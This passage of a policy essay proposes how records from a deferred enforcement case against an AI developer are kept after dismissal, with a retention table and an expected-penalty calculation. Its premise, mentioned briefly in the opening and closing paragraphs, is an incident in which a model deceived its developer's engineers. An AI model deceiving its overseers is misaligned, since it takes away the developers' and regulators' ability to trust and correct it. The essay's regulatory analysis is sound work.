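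After dismissal, the AI office should normally have to notify the company and get a judge's permission before it inspects these files. In Maryland, prosecutors usually need a court hearing to get access to expunged criminal records, but a judge can skip the hearing if the police need the record for a pending investigation and a delay would jeopardise the investigation or endanger life or property. An AI office that suspected the same deception in a newly released model should be able to get these files just as quickly.

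Keeping the evidence is also risky, because someone could steal a model that is good at hacking, and the logs could contain private conversations with users. The company should store the model offline, remove personal information that investigators don't need and restrict access to a few named people. If the model is too dangerous to keep even under those conditions, the regulator could approve destroying it after an independent expert has tested it and recorded the results. Investigators would then be unable to run any tests devised later.

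### Who should see each record

| Record | Who can see it | Permitted uses | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the incident | Everyone sees a summary; regulators see the full report | Safety, research and purchasing decisions | Summary permanently; full report as long as the technical evidence |
| Allegation | Attorney general, and a court if it reviews a new deferral | Deciding whether to offer another deferral | 5 years after dismissal |
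| Agreed statement of facts | Attorney general and courts; direct victims if a judge agrees | Reviving or reopening the case, or proving the old breach after a new one | 5 years after dismissal |
| Conditions | Everyone | Reporting breaches and judging the deal | Permanently |
| Compliance reports | Attorney general, AI office and auditor | Supervision, reviving the case, proving a false statement and sharing anonymised lessons | 5 years after dismissal |
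| Dismissal order | Everyone | Showing how the case ended; officials can use it against the company for 5 years | Permanently |
| Technical evidence | AI office, auditor, courts and any new owner of the model | Investigating similar behaviour and proving what happened | 5 years after dismissal, or while related models are in use |

The limited-use record of the deferral would also last five years. A court could extend any of these periods for evidence it needed in a pending case. The attorney general could obtain most of these arrangements by agreement, but the limits on other agencies and private litigants would need a statute.

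### How much a dismissal would still be worth

A supporter of clearing the record could object to the whole scheme, because a company has less reason to earn a dismissal if so much of the file survives it. How much weaker that incentive becomes depends on what the state can do with the records it keeps.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that New York will penalise it for another violation within five years of dismissal. As in the earlier example, counting the 2027 failure would add $1 million on average to the maximum penalty. If the attorney general had a 60% chance of proving that failure, the surviving evidence would cost the developer up to $600,000 on average.

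| What happens to the 2027 case | Penalty now | Average extra penalty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state penalises it | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| The state defers it and keeps the evidence | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| The state defers it and clears the record | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These are maximum penalties, and the probabilities are invented. On these figures, a deferral that kept the evidence would still save the company $1.4 million, 70% of what it would save if the state cleared everything. Meeting the deferral's conditions would cost the company something in either case.

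The Harris County results also suggest that a dismissal can be valuable even when the record survives, but the Boston results suggest that the record itself causes much of the harm. Neither group of defendants closely resembles a large developer.

Some developers may worry more about the named summary than about the penalty. A company that sells mainly to hospitals could turn down the deferral to keep its customers from learning that one of its models had deceived the company's engineers. But the attorney general would then probably sue, and the complaint would describe the incident publicly, without the company's reply beside it.
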